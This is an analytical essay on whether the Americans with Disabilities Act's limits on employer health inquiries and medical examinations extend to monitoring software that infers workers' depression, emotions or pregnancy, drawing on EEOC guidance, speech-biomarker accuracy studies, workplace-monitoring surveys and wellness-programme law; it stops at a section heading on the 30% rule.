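# The Americans with Disabilities Act's Limits on Health Inquiries as a Precedent for Restricting AI That Infers Workers' Health

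## What the ADA forbids employers to ask, and why AI raises a new question

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) is a 1990 US civil rights law that forbids discrimination against people with disabilities. Title I bans such discrimination in employment and limits what employers may find out about workers' disabilities. With a few exceptions, they may not ask employees about disabilities or require medical examinations unless the job calls for it. In 1990, employers usually found out through a question on a form, an interview or a visit to the company doctor. Software can now estimate a worker's mood, tiredness, pregnancy or illness from data the workplace already collects, without asking any questions. It is unclear whether the ADA's limits on questions and examinations cover these estimates.

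Suppose a claims clerk has depression and has told nobody at work. Her manager could ask her whether she has it. Or, without anyone asking, software on her computer could log how long she holds down each key and how long she pauses between keys, and send her manager a weekly estimate of the chance that she is depressed. Her manager would have this estimate even though it may well be wrong. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (Ren, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found no single habit of typing or phone use that tracked depression consistently.

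The ADA clearly prohibits a manager from asking a clerk about a disability unless the employer can justify the question by the needs of the job. A firm that uses software to infer the clerk's health has not asked her anything or sent her to a doctor. Whether it has still made an "inquiry" or required a "medical examination", the two things the statute restricts, depends on how broadly those terms are read.

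### The rule and its three stages

The ADA's limits on employers' health inquiries are in 42 U.S.C. 12112(d), and their strictness changes as a person moves from applicant to employee.

Before making a job offer, an employer may not give an applicant a medical examination or ask whether the applicant has a disability, what kind it is, or how severe it is. The employer may ask whether the applicant can do the work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title I, says in its *Questions and Answers* on the subject that the ban covers health questions even when they relate to the job.

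An employer has much more freedom between the offer and the first day of work. It may require a medical examination and make the job depend on the results if it examines all new employees, keeps the results confidential and uses them only as the ADA allows. The examination need not be related to the job, but an employer that rejects someone because of a disability must show that its reason was job-related.

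Once the person is at work, the employer again may not "require a medical examination" or "make inquiries of an employee" about the existence, nature or severity of a disability, unless it shows that the examination or inquiry is "job-related and consistent with business necessity" (roughly, that the employer has good evidence of a medical problem that affects the work). It may also offer voluntary medical checks as part of a workplace health programme, and may always ask whether someone can do the job. These limits bind private, state and local government employers with fifteen or more staff.

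If the clerk applies for a different job with the same employer, the EEOC treats her as an applicant for that job, so the stricter rule protects her again. A supervisor who knows about her health may not tell the person interviewing her.

The ADA's rule for current employees covers "inquiries of an employee", which on an ordinary reading means asking a person something. Software that monitors typing does not ask anyone anything. The EEOC's regulation, *Prohibited medical examinations and inquiries* in the Code of Federal Regulations, instead covers inquiries "as to whether an employee is an individual with a disability", without the phrase "of an employee". An employer could violate that version by querying a database. The employer's lawyers would presumably make the plausible argument that an agency cannot by regulation widen a ban that Congress wrote more narrowly.

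### Why Congress restricted the question itself

Congress banned discrimination against disabled workers and also restricted employers' health questions because of how employers had used them. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* (2000) recounts that many employers asked applicants and employees about their physical and mental condition and used the answers to exclude people who could do the work, especially those with conditions nobody could see, such as epilepsy, diabetes, heart disease, cancer and mental illness. Training material from the Mid-Atlantic ADA Center (2019) quotes a Senate report that gives nearly the same list and calls these conditions "so-called hidden disabilities".

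The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) on job applicants describes people who answered medical questions while filling in the application form or giving references. If rejected, they could not tell whether the cause was their illness, a lack of experience or a bad reference, which made discrimination hard to fight. Congress therefore made employers judge an applicant's other qualifications before asking medical questions. It also counted exposing a person's condition as a harm in itself. A House report quoted in an EEOC note gives the example of a person with cancer who "may object merely to being identified, independent of the consequences".

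Both reasons apply almost unchanged to the typing software. A clerk who misses a promotion after six months of weekly estimates is in the same position as the rejected applicant, or perhaps a worse one, because she may not know that the estimates exist. And if the label "probably depressed" carries a stigma, it does so whether she told the manager herself or the software inferred it from her typing.

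A statute's purpose does not settle its scope, however, and the ADA has never forbidden employers to know about workers' health. In one of the EEOC's examples, a supervisor overhears a secretary tell a colleague that she has found a lump in her breast and fears cancer. She still does her job as efficiently as before, so the employer may not question her about it or send her for an examination, but the EEOC finds no fault with the overhearing. Managers may also notice that someone squints at the screen or seems short of breath. A firm could defend its software by comparing it to a very observant supervisor. The weak point of that defence is that the supervisor did not set out to learn about the lump, whereas the firm installed the software to learn about workers' health.

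Most of Title I protects a "qualified individual" with a disability, but the limits on examinations and inquiries at work protect any "employee". The EEOC concluded in 2000 that workers without disabilities could therefore sue, reasoning that a worker who had to prove a disability to stop the questions would have to reveal what the rule lets her keep private. Federal appeals courts were divided at the time. Those in the West had accepted claims without proof of disability, while the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had required plaintiffs to be qualified individuals with disabilities.

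Public Citizen (2025), an advocacy group, filed a Supreme Court brief in the case of John Nawara, whose employer, a jury found, had subjected him to an unjustified examination or inquiry. Nawara had no disability, and nobody thought he had one. By then the employer did not dispute that the ban covers everyone, and the remaining question was what he could recover. Decot reports in *Appeals court says disability not required in order to recover back pay* that the appeals court had allowed such employees to recover lost wages. This breadth matters for AI because monitoring software scores the whole office. If the law treats the score as an inquiry or an examination, a healthy worker whom the software wrongly marks as depressed also has a claim.

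### What counts as an inquiry

The statute defines neither of its two terms, but the EEOC defines both. It calls a question or series of questions a disability-related inquiry if it is "likely to elicit information about a disability". Examples include asking whether someone has or ever had a disability, requesting medical documents about it, and asking about prescription drugs, genetic information or past claims for workplace injuries. Employers may not ask a colleague, a relative or a doctor for this information instead. A manager may ask "How are you?", ask a worker who looks ill whether she feels all right, ask someone with cold symptoms whether the cause is an allergy, or ask how a colleague broke a leg. A manager may also ask a pregnant employee when her baby is due, since pregnancy is not in itself a disability under the ADA.

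These permitted questions would do little to expose a hidden illness. The 1995 guidance for applicants gives a more exact test, which also applies to employees: a question is not disability-related if it has many possible answers and only some of them would reveal a disability. An employer may thus ask how often an applicant missed work in the last job, because people miss work for many reasons, such as childcare, but may not ask how many days the applicant was sick. Raw typing data resembles the attendance question, because people may type slowly for many reasons, such as being tired, distracted or new to a keyboard. The weekly estimate resembles the question about sick days, because the software has discarded the other explanations and reported the medical one.

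Under the EEOC's reading, an employer can make an "inquiry" without asking anything. The agency's list of inquiries includes monitoring whether an employee takes medication, and it cites a police department that monitored staff who used psychiatric drugs. In a footnote, the EEOC adds that the ban extends to "indirect or surreptitious inquiries", such as searching a worker's belongings to confirm a suspicion about her health. It relies on *Doe v. Kohn Nast & Graf*, a 1994 decision of a federal trial court in Pennsylvania. The employer knew that a member of staff was sick, searched his office and found a letter indicating that he had AIDS. The court treated the search as an unlawful medical inquiry.

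The footnote is the clerk's best argument, because searching an office and analysing keystrokes are both ways of finding out without asking, and the typing software is if anything more covert. But the employer in *Doe* searched for proof about one man it already suspected, and found a document that stated his condition. The firm in the example suspects nobody in particular, and gets a guess from data it may have had good reasons to collect. A court could extend the principle to the firm's case, but the 1994 decision does not require it to.

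### What counts as a medical examination

The EEOC defines a medical examination as a "procedure or test that seeks information about" a person's physical or mental impairments or health. This is wider than the definition of an inquiry in one respect, because it takes in health generally and not only disability. A tool that estimates pregnancy might escape as an inquiry and still count as an examination. The agency's short *Questions and Answers* on the same guidance narrows the definition by adding that a health care professional usually gives the test, or that it usually takes place in a medical setting. To decide doubtful cases, the 2000 guidance lists seven factors:

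1. whether a health care professional gives the test;
2. whether a health care professional interprets the results;
3. whether its design aims at revealing an impairment or the state of someone's health;
4. whether it is invasive;
5. whether it measures how well someone performs a task, or how the body responds to the effort;
6. whether people normally take it in a medical setting;
7. whether it involves medical equipment.

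Usually several factors together decide whether a test is medical, though a single one may be enough. Medical tests include blood pressure screening, cholesterol tests, X-rays, breath tests for alcohol, lung function tests and psychological tests that aim to identify a mental disorder. Tests for current illegal drug use are not medical, nor are agility tests, fitness tests, lie detector tests, or personality tests that measure honesty, preferences or habits.

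An applicant who carries a thirty-pound box across a room has not taken a medical examination, but an employer that then checks the applicant's heart rate has conducted one. A polygraph also records the body's responses, but the EEOC explained in 1995 that it is not a medical examination because it measures changes in those responses to judge whether people believe what they are saying, not to assess their health. Whether a bodily measurement counts as medical therefore depends partly on what the employer wants to conclude from it. Software that reads a pulse and reports "stress" could plausibly be classified either way.

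Most of the seven factors favor the firm that uses the typing software. No doctor or nurse runs the software or interprets its score, nothing enters the clerk's body, and she uses a keyboard at her own desk. The factor about tasks is harder to apply because typing is part of her job, but the software treats her typing rhythm as a symptom instead of measuring how well she types. The design factor clearly weighs against the firm because the software was built to detect depression.

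The eighth factor in the 1995 guidance, whether the employer is trying to determine the person's health or impairments, would have helped the clerk. In 2000 the EEOC presented its list as the earlier one but left this factor out. The omission matters most to an employer that buys a general productivity package, gets a mood score along with it and says that it never wanted one. The agency's 1995 example of an invented "RUOK Test" suggests that such an employer would not be safe. The EEOC classes that test as medical because it reflects traits that lead to identifying excessive anxiety, depression and certain compulsive disorders. The statute's verb *require* is another obstacle for the clerk. An employer that sends her to a clinic plainly requires an examination, but one that analyses her ordinary work requires only that she work. She would have to argue that making her use the monitored computer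 amounts to requiring an examination.

### The separate medical file

The ADA also governs how employers handle health information they have lawfully obtained. They must collect it on separate forms, keep it in separate medical files, and treat it as a confidential medical record. Supervisors may learn about necessary restrictions on someone's work and about accommodations (adjustments that allow a disabled person to do the job). First aid and safety staff may learn of a condition that might need emergency treatment, and government investigators may see what they need to check compliance. The EEOC also allows employers to disclose the information to workers' compensation bodies, which handle claims for injuries at work, and to use it for insurance purposes.

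The confidentiality duty also covers information from voluntary health programmes, and the EEOC extends it to anything employees disclose voluntarily. Employers must keep protecting these records after an employee leaves. In 1995 the EEOC said that an ordinary personnel file may note that someone took sick leave but may not include a diagnosis or a description of symptoms.

A weekly depression estimate looks far more like a diagnosis than a note of sick leave, and a firm that treated it as medical information could not show it on a manager's dashboard beside sales figures. But the duty to keep medical information in separate files depends on how the employer got it. If using the software is neither a medical inquiry nor a medical examination, and the clerk has disclosed nothing, that duty does not obviously apply to the estimate. The firm would then face fewer restrictions on its guess about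 her depression than on her own account of it.

### Three senses of "precedent"

Lawyers ordinarily use "precedent" to mean a court decision that later courts follow. People who call the ADA a precedent for restricting AI may mean something looser, and it helps to distinguish three meanings.

The narrowest question is whether the typing software made an "inquiry" or required a "medical examination" under section 12112(d) of the ADA as it stands. The judge in the clerk's case decides this from the words of the statute and earlier rulings on them, and cannot add what Congress left out unless Congress amends the law.

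In a wider sense, the precedent includes the ADA as the EEOC interprets it. Much of what helps the clerk comes from the agency and is not in the statute, including the definitions, the seven factors, the RUOK Test example, and the footnote on surreptitious inquiries. An advocate who relies on these is asking a court to accept the agency's interpretation.

The ADA can also serve as a pattern for new legislation. A state that wants to restrict health inference, meaning conclusions about a worker's health that software draws from other data, would not have to persuade anyone that a keystroke log is a question. Its legislature can copy the ADA's structure, which stops employers from learning about health without a job-related reason, protects every worker, and keeps what employers do learn confidential. It can then write "infer" where Congress wrote "make inquiries". If the clerk lost in court,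 that would be a reason to pass such a law.

The EEOC's reading needs particular care because its guidance does not bind courts. The 2000 document carries a notice that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law". Brown (2018) makes the same point in a legal brief, *Revisiting Disability-Related-Inquiries and Medical Examinations Under Title I of the ADA*, but considers the guidance important in clarifying what the ADA's employment rules intend. The brief already named employers' use of "big data" as a reason to look at these rules again. Judges often cite EEOC guidance when a legal issue is new, as Insurance Journal's *EEOC Scraps Guidance That Expanded Workplace Protections for LGBTQ Workers* (2026) notes, and software that infers illness raises a new issue.

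The EEOC can also withdraw guidance quickly. In January the EEOC (2026) voted 2–1 to rescind its guidance on workplace harassment, which was less than two years old. In October it withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect. The 2000 guidance on medical inquiries has no expiry date and remains in force until the commission rescinds or replaces it. The clerk would then lose the footnote on surreptitious inquiries and have only the text of the statute to rely on.

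## What monitoring software can infer about health, and how accurately

Whichever version of the ADA's rule a court applies to the clerk, it will want to know how her manager got the weekly estimate and how often such estimates are right. How the software works affects whether using it resembles asking a question or giving a medical test. Its error rate affects whether an employer could justify using it and how many healthy people it wrongly labels. Voice analysis offers the best evidence on both points, because call centres already score their workers' speech and several research groups tested depression detection from speech in 2025 and 2026.

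### From a phone call to a score

Software infers someone's health in four steps, starting with a signal. In a call centre, the signal is the audio of each call, which the firm may already record for training and quality checks. Elsewhere it may be typing rhythm, webcam pictures, the text of messages or heart rate from a watch.

The software then turns the signal into features, which are measurements that can be compared across people. Clinicians have long noticed that people with depression tend to speak more slowly, say less and vary their pitch less. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* reports that they also use "I," "me" and negative words more often. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, ignored the words and computed 375 measurements from each recording,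 covering pitch, small irregularities in the voice, the spread of sound energy across frequencies, and the timing of speech and silence. Other developers skip hand-picked measurements and feed raw audio to a neural network.

Developers then train the model on recordings of people whose condition they already know, which usually means that each person answered a questionnaire. A common one, the PHQ-8, asks how often the person has had each of eight symptoms of depression and scores each answer from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more out of 24 is the usual cut-off for depression. Developers adjust the model until its output comes close to the questionnaire totals.

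*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,007 phone calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. The case managers read the questionnaire aloud during the calls, so annotators covered that part of the audio with white noise and cut it from the transcripts to keep the software from picking up the answers. One model processed the member's voice and another the transcript, and the developers combined the two results into a predicted score. They tuned the system on 1,336 calls and tested it on the other 671, which came from people none of whom were in the first group.

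In the last step, the model turns a new person's recording into a score, and the vendor or the employer sets the threshold above which that score counts as a warning. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so a firm that wants to miss nobody will flag more people without the condition.

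The training data matters under the ADA because an employer would need a business necessity before giving the clerk a PHQ-8, which asks directly about symptoms. Software trained on PHQ-8 totals estimates the score she would have received. The employer can reply that she never filled anything in, and the statute's wording gives that reply some force. But the employer would have a harder time comparing the software to an observant supervisor, because the software was trained only to predict scores on a medical questionnaire.

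### Cogito, from soldiers to call centres

The software of Cogito, now part of the call-centre technology company Verint, shows how closely related health tools and management tools can be. Joshua Feast, then a business student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the MIT professor Alex Pentland founded Cogito in 2007. Pentland's group had built name badges with sensors that recorded how people moved and spoke in conversation. According to MIT News' *Watch your tone*, the researchers used these data, but not the words people said, to predict the outcomes of job interviews, investment pitches and dates with 70 to 80% accuracy.

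Cogito first worked in health care, with grants from the Department of Veterans Affairs, the National Institute of Mental Health and others, and built a phone app to monitor symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *Cogito merges technology and behavioral science to aid Mass General patients* (2018), the company's chief behavioural scientist told MedCity News that Cogito began with "the idea of being able to automatically detect distress and depression" from how people speak.

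Cogito's call-centre product measures pauses, interruptions, vocal strain and speed on both sides of a call and prompts the agent during the call. According to the company's *Real-Time Coaching and Guidance for Your Agents*, it processes over 200 acoustic signals in a few hundred milliseconds. Mitchell (2024) reports in *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations* that Verint completed its purchase of Cogito in October 2024 and released a bot that scores the customer's and the employee's experience separately, live on every call. Verint offers these scores instead of the "lagging indicators provided by customer and employee surveys".

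An employer that once asked its agents whether they were content can now have software estimate the answer on each call. Verint sells its employee score as a measure of satisfaction, not health. Under the EEOC's interpretation, the score is therefore probably closer to asking "How are you?" than to a depression test, and the agency's treatment of the polygraph supports this comparison.

A worker's lawyer would answer by citing the company's own marketing. Cogito's *Powering the Teams Behind Great CX & EX* describes its emotion technology as first validated by helping clinicians detect early signs of PTSD and other disorders in returning soldiers. This is evidence that an earlier version was meant to reveal impairments, which bears on the EEOC's design factor. A court might give the history little weight, since a method's original purpose need not be its present one. But the old and new measurements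 overlap. An agent who becomes depressed may well pause more and speak more slowly, and if her score fell as a result, her supervisor would see the effect of an illness labeled as job satisfaction.

The evidence on Verint's *CX/EX Scoring Bot* page consists of commercial results. A health plan's customer loyalty rating rose 16%, and a telecoms company saved $4 million by getting new staff up to standard sooner. Neither result shows that the employee score accurately reflects how agents feel.

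### Accuracy on new people

Papers on depression detection from speech often report accuracy above 90%. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to distrust such figures in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*. They used a well-known collection of clinical interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom scored as depressed, and set aside some of the speech of 38 people for testing. They trained each model in two ways, using the same amount of speech each time. In one, all the training speech came from the other 151 people. In the other, some of it came from the 38 test speakers, but from different passages than those in the test.

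One model for detecting depression from speech was 97.65% accurate when its training data included the test speakers and 58.74% accurate when it did not. Further tests suggest that the model was recognizing familiar voices. When trained on the 38 test speakers, it could identify which of them was talking with about 91% accuracy, compared with less than 3% for guessing. It could therefore match a voice to the label attached to that voice in training, with little need to detect depression. The best model was about 70% accurate on new speakers. A program that labeled everyone as not depressed would score about the same, since 133 of the 189 people in the collection were not depressed, although the proportion among the 38 test speakers may have differed.

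For workplaces, only the results on people whose recordings were not used in training are relevant. An employer normally has no diagnoses to attach to its workers' voices, and one that did would already hold the information that the ADA restricts. A clinic that sees the same patients for years, though, could legitimately train on their old recordings.

Karlin and colleagues report the most favourable of these results. They tested the software on ordinary calls, made outside a laboratory, by 671 people who were new to it. At the cut-off of 10, its sensitivity and specificity were both 72%. Given one person above the cut-off and one below, it ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time (a measure called the AUC, on which guessing scores 50%). Its predicted total was off by about 4 points on average, and 5 points separate one grade of severity from the next.

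The questionnaire may have caused some of the errors. Therapists listened to 42 calls in which the software and the questionnaire disagreed widely, without knowing either result, and their ratings matched the software's twice as often as the questionnaire's. However, staff of Ellipsis Health, which built the model, co-wrote the study and ran the analysis. More than four in five of the test callers were talking to mental health case managers, so what they said probably revealed far more about mood than an agent's conversation about a late parcel would. The researchers also had no data on race or ethnicity.

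Wiley and colleagues took the open-source Kintsugi voice model, which its developers trained on calls from about 35,000 people, and tested it unchanged on other groups. On two collections of interviews with US adults, its AUC was about 0.71. On recordings that 136 pregnant women made at home or wherever they had a computer, its AUC against the PHQ-8 was 0.51, which is chance. On the same recordings, its AUC was 0.645 against a modified version of a questionnaire designed for new and expectant mothers. The researchers suspect that the PHQ-8 picks up tiredness and poor sleep, which pregnancy causes anyway, while the model responds to distress. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

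The model also appeared to do better when the women spoke freely. Against the questionnaire for mothers, it scored 0.65 when they talked about their pregnancies and 0.54 when they read a set passage aloud, though the researchers did not formally test the difference. If the difference is real, tools that analyse call-centre agents could be less accurate, because agents often follow a script.

No tool in these studies detected pregnancy itself, though Wiley and colleagues note that pregnancy changes the voice through hormones and breathing. A classifier in their study separated pregnant women's recordings from the other interviews with an AUC of nearly 0.9. This does not show that the classifier can detect pregnancy, because the two sets of recordings also differed in topic and in how they came to be recorded, and the comparison groups included men.

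Other illnesses further complicate detection. Depression is common among people with multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues, 2025) used English recordings from the general population and German recordings from people with the disease. Its models detected depressive mood with an average recall of 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* reports accuracy on Brazilian voice messages similar to that of a standard questionnaire, though its sample diversity and control over recording conditions were limited. The review by Ren and colleagues suggests that results for typing and phone use are less settled.

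An employer might use these weaknesses as a defence, arguing that if the clerk's score is little better than a guess, the software has not obtained any information about her health. This argument has some appeal against the ban on inquiries, because a tool that performs at chance is not *likely to elicit* anything about a disability. It works less well against the ban on medical examinations, since an inaccurate test still *seeks* information about health. The defence is also awkward for the employer, which would have to explain why it paid for the score.

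### Whether voices and faces reveal emotion

Many workplace products are marketed as detecting emotion, with no mention of illness. According to MIT News, Cogito's software treats a customer's fast talking or interrupting as a possible sign of annoyance, and an unusual run of long pauses as a possible sign of disapproval or confusion. Disapproval and confusion are different states of mind, and a bad line or speaking a second language would also produce pauses.

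The voice does carry some information about how a person feels. In the study of pregnant women, the Kintsugi model's score rose with how much a woman reported crying, with a correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with sadness, anxiety and feeling overwhelmed were around 0.2. Of the 17 correlations examined, only the one with crying remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. That may interest a researcher who compares large groups, but a supervisor could learn almost nothing from it about one agent.

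Software that infers emotions from faces has a similar problem. Some vendors combine facial analysis with heart rate, voice and eye tracking, which gives the software more to measure but does not establish that a particular expression goes with a particular feeling. Service workers, for example, smile at customers because the job requires it. *AB 1883* (2026), a bill analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists inferences about workers' emotions among practices it calls "scientifically questionable". This is a judgement by legislative staff, not an experimental result, but lawmakers have acted on similar doubts, and the European Union already restricts emotion recognition at work.

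### What a warning is worth in an ordinary office

Even a tool that performed better than those in the studies would mislead a manager, because most workers are not depressed. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 8% of whom have depression, and buys a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Of the 80 people with depression, the tool flags 64 and misses 16. Of the 920 without it, the tool clears 736 and flags 184. The manager receives 248 names, and 64 of them, about 26%, belong to people with depression. In general:

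share of flagged people who have the condition = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The share of a tool's warnings that are correct depends as much on prevalence, the share of the group with the condition, as on the quality of the tool. In Karlin and colleagues' study, more than half of the test callers, 379 of 671, scored above the questionnaire's cut-off. At 72% sensitivity and specificity, about 77% of the warnings in such a group would be correct, compared with about 18% in the office.

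| Tool and group | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 employees, 8% depressed | 64 | 184 | 26% |
| 72% for both, as in Karlin and colleagues, same employees | 58 | 258 | 18% |
| 85% for both, same employees | 68 | 138 | 33% |
| 72% for both, 671 callers, 379 above the cut-off | 273 | 82 | 77% |

The 85% in the table is the accuracy Wiley and colleagues give for the full nine-question version of the PHQ-8, based on checks against diagnostic interviews. Even this questionnaire, whose results developers treat as correct, would be wrong about two of every three people it flagged in this office. At 80% sensitivity, a tool would need about 93% specificity for half of its warnings to be correct.

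Weekly scoring makes things worse. If the tool's mistakes were random from week to week, a healthy worker would have a one in five chance of a warning each week, and nearly everyone in the firm would get at least one within six months. If the mistakes came from stable traits, such as a naturally slow and level voice, the tool would flag the same healthy people every week, and the repeated warnings would look like confirmation.

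Doctors can tolerate false alarms because they can follow them up. A clinic would interview all 248 people and find the 64 who were flagged correctly. The firm cannot easily do that, because it would need a business necessity to ask about their health, and a warning that is wrong three times in four is poor evidence of one. The manager may therefore have no lawful way to check which warnings are right.

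### How common monitoring is

Most US firms already collect the kind of data from which software could infer health. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. Its report *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* found that 90% of the US managers worked for firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These tools need not involve AI. They include software that draws up shift schedules, but also tools that monitor the tone of calls and emails or track workers' fatigue or alertness. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, uses the same survey to report that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations.

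Workers report less monitoring than managers do. Equitable Growth (2026) published results from a 2024 survey in which 69% of US workers reported some form of electronic monitoring, including 52% on their devices, 45% by camera and 27% by location. LPE Project's *Your boss is probably spying on you* describes the sample as nationally representative, with nearly 1,300 workers. Some of the gap between this survey and the OECD's must come from the OECD's broader definition, and some perhaps from workers not knowing what their employer collects.

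Wearables are much rarer. KFF's *2023 Employer Health Benefits Survey* found that, among firms with 50 or more employees that offer health benefits, 10% collected data from workers' apps or devices for a wellness programme, about the same as the 11% in 2019. That figure leaves out devices that employers issue for safety or productivity, which the EEOC covers in a separate fact sheet. The California committee's analysis describes wearables that record how often workers go to the bathroom. Patterns in those records might well suggest pregnancy or a bowel disease.

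These surveys mostly measure data collection, so they do not show how many employers score the data for signs of illness. Other federal law would do little to prevent that collection. Biometric Update's *Digital surveillance tools are reshaping workplace privacy, GAO warns* summarises the view of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts covert interception of messages but does not cover most keystroke logging, location tracking or productivity scoring.

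### The webcam suit in New Jersey

Two lawsuits from 2026 connect monitoring with workers' health, but neither tests whether software may infer it. *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026) reports that 26 Meta employees allege the company used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to select people on medical or parental leave for redundancy. An employer already knows who is on leave, so that dispute is about how Meta chose whom to dismiss.

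The other suit comes from Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, who had worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions since 2018. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes her allegations. In August the company told her that software called Sentinel AI would photograph her through her webcam about every three minutes, some 160 times a day. She objected that the pressure could trigger a flare-up of her lupus, an autoimmune disease, and her doctor wrote to ask for less frequent monitoring. She alleges that the company told her to accept the system, commute daily to an office three hours away, or lose her job, and that it dismissed her on 8 September.

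Her lawyers argue that Sutherland failed to provide a reasonable accommodation under the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination. The reported allegations do not include a claim that the software estimated her health. Her employer learned of the lupus because she and her doctor disclosed it, as workers who ask for an accommodation generally must. If she won, New Jersey employers might have to adjust monitoring that makes a worker ill, but the ruling would not clarify whether they may use monitoring to detect illness.

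## Voluntary wellness programmes: AARP v. EEOC and the Yale settlement

Some workers reveal an illness to ask for an accommodation, as Von Sander-Timinski did, and others to get cheaper health insurance. Employers' plans cover almost 157 million Americans under 65, according to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), and some employers cut the premium for staff who fill in a health questionnaire or have their cholesterol tested. The ADA doesn't require these employers to show a business necessity, because it makes an exception for voluntary health programmes.

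An employer that wants to use AI openly to infer its workers' health would probably rely on the ADA's exception for voluntary health programmes. The scope of that exception depends on what counts as "voluntary". Since 2019 the EEOC has had no rule on how much an employer may pay workers to take part, or charge them for refusing.

### An exception for programmes that workers choose

Under the statute, an employer "may conduct voluntary medical examinations, including voluntary medical histories" as part of a health programme open to employees at the work site. A 1990 House committee report shows that members of Congress had in mind workplace screening for high blood pressure, weight and cancer. The committee accepted such programmes if they were voluntary and if employers kept the records confidential and did not use them to limit anyone's health insurance or career.

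Congress did not define "voluntary". In its 2000 guidance, the EEOC called a programme voluntary if the employer neither requires workers to take part nor penalises those who do not. The guidance did not address rewards. *Written Testimony of Christopher Kuczynski Acting Associate Legal Counsel, EEOC* (Kuczynski, 2013) explains that most programmes in 2000 did not pay people to join.

By 2013 many employers offered incentives. In one survey that Kuczynski cited, nearly 90% of 120 employers did, and they planned to spend an average of $521 per employee that year, twice the figure for 2009. Workers had begun to complain to the EEOC. One employer charged $20 every two weeks to anyone who did not complete a health questionnaire, and another stopped contributing to the insurance of those who refused. A man who missed a testing session because he was in hospital alleged that his employer told him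 his coverage had ended.

The EEOC's definition rules out penalties, but an employer can present almost any penalty as a reward. Suppose one firm charges $2,000 a year for insurance and deducts $500 for staff who complete a questionnaire, while another charges $1,500 and adds $500 for staff who refuse. At both firms, staff who answer pay $1,500 and staff who refuse pay $2,000. Kuczynski left it to the commissioners to decide whether the ADA allowed any meaningful distinction between the two arrangements.

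In a 2009 letter that did not bind the commission, the EEOC's lawyers concluded that a programme is not voluntary if workers who skip the questionnaire cannot get health insurance at all, but they took no position on less severe penalties.

### Participatory and health-contingent programmes

Employers and their advisers usually sort wellness programmes into categories from the rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) rather than the ADA. HIPAA stops group health plans from charging one worker more than another because of a health factor, such as a medical condition or a disability, but it allows discounts for wellness programmes. In 2006 three federal departments divided those programmes into two kinds, and the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, largely wrote their rules into statute. The Department of Labor's *FAQs about Affordable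 Care Act and Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (2026) describe the current rules.

In a participatory programme, the reward does not depend on meeting any health-related standard. Examples include paying for a gym membership, rewarding people who attend a health seminar, or rewarding a diagnostic test whatever its result. In a health-contingent programme, the reward does depend on such a standard, and these programmes come in two forms:

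- An activity-only programme rewards people for doing something related to health, such as finishing a walking programme.
- An outcome-based programme rewards people for reaching or keeping a result, such as a certain cholesterol level or not smoking.

Employers that run health-contingent programmes have more duties. They must give people a chance to earn the reward at least once a year. Their health-contingent rewards together may not exceed 30% of the total cost of employee-only cover, or 50% if the programme aims to prevent or reduce tobacco use. If dependants can take part, the 30% is calculated on the cost of the cover that includes them.

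The employer must also offer another way to earn the reward, which the rules call a "reasonable alternative standard". As Porte Brown's *New Federal Guidance Addresses Employer-Sponsored Wellness Programs* (2026) explains, an outcome-based programme must offer this alternative to anyone who misses the target. An activity-only programme may need to offer it only to people whose health makes the activity unreasonably difficult or medically inadvisable.

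HIPAA does not cap rewards in participatory programmes, because the cap is meant to keep sick workers from paying more than healthy ones, and everyone can earn these rewards by taking part.

The ADA's limits instead depend on whether a programme includes disability-related questions or medical examinations. Kuczynski gave the example of a programme that requires only a certain amount of exercise. It includes neither, so the employer's duty under the ADA is to make reasonable accommodations that let disabled workers take part and earn the reward. HIPAA does not limit rewards for filling in a health questionnaire, because nobody has to give a healthy answer, but the ADA restricts the questions themselves. Both laws apply to a cholesterol target, because the worker has to take a blood test and pass it.

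Large employers attach money to completing a health questionnaire much more often than to biometric results. KFF's *Health Screening and Health Promotion and Wellness Programs* (2024) covers firms with 200 or more workers that offer health benefits. Of these firms, 56% offered a health questionnaire, and 54% of those attached a reward or penalty to it, or about 30% of all the firms covered. While 44% offered biometric screening, such as blood pressure and body mass index measurements, only 14% of those tied money to the results, or about 6% of all the firms covered. The HIPAA cap applies to the less common practice of tying money to results, while the ADA's test of voluntariness applies to both.

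### The 30% rule

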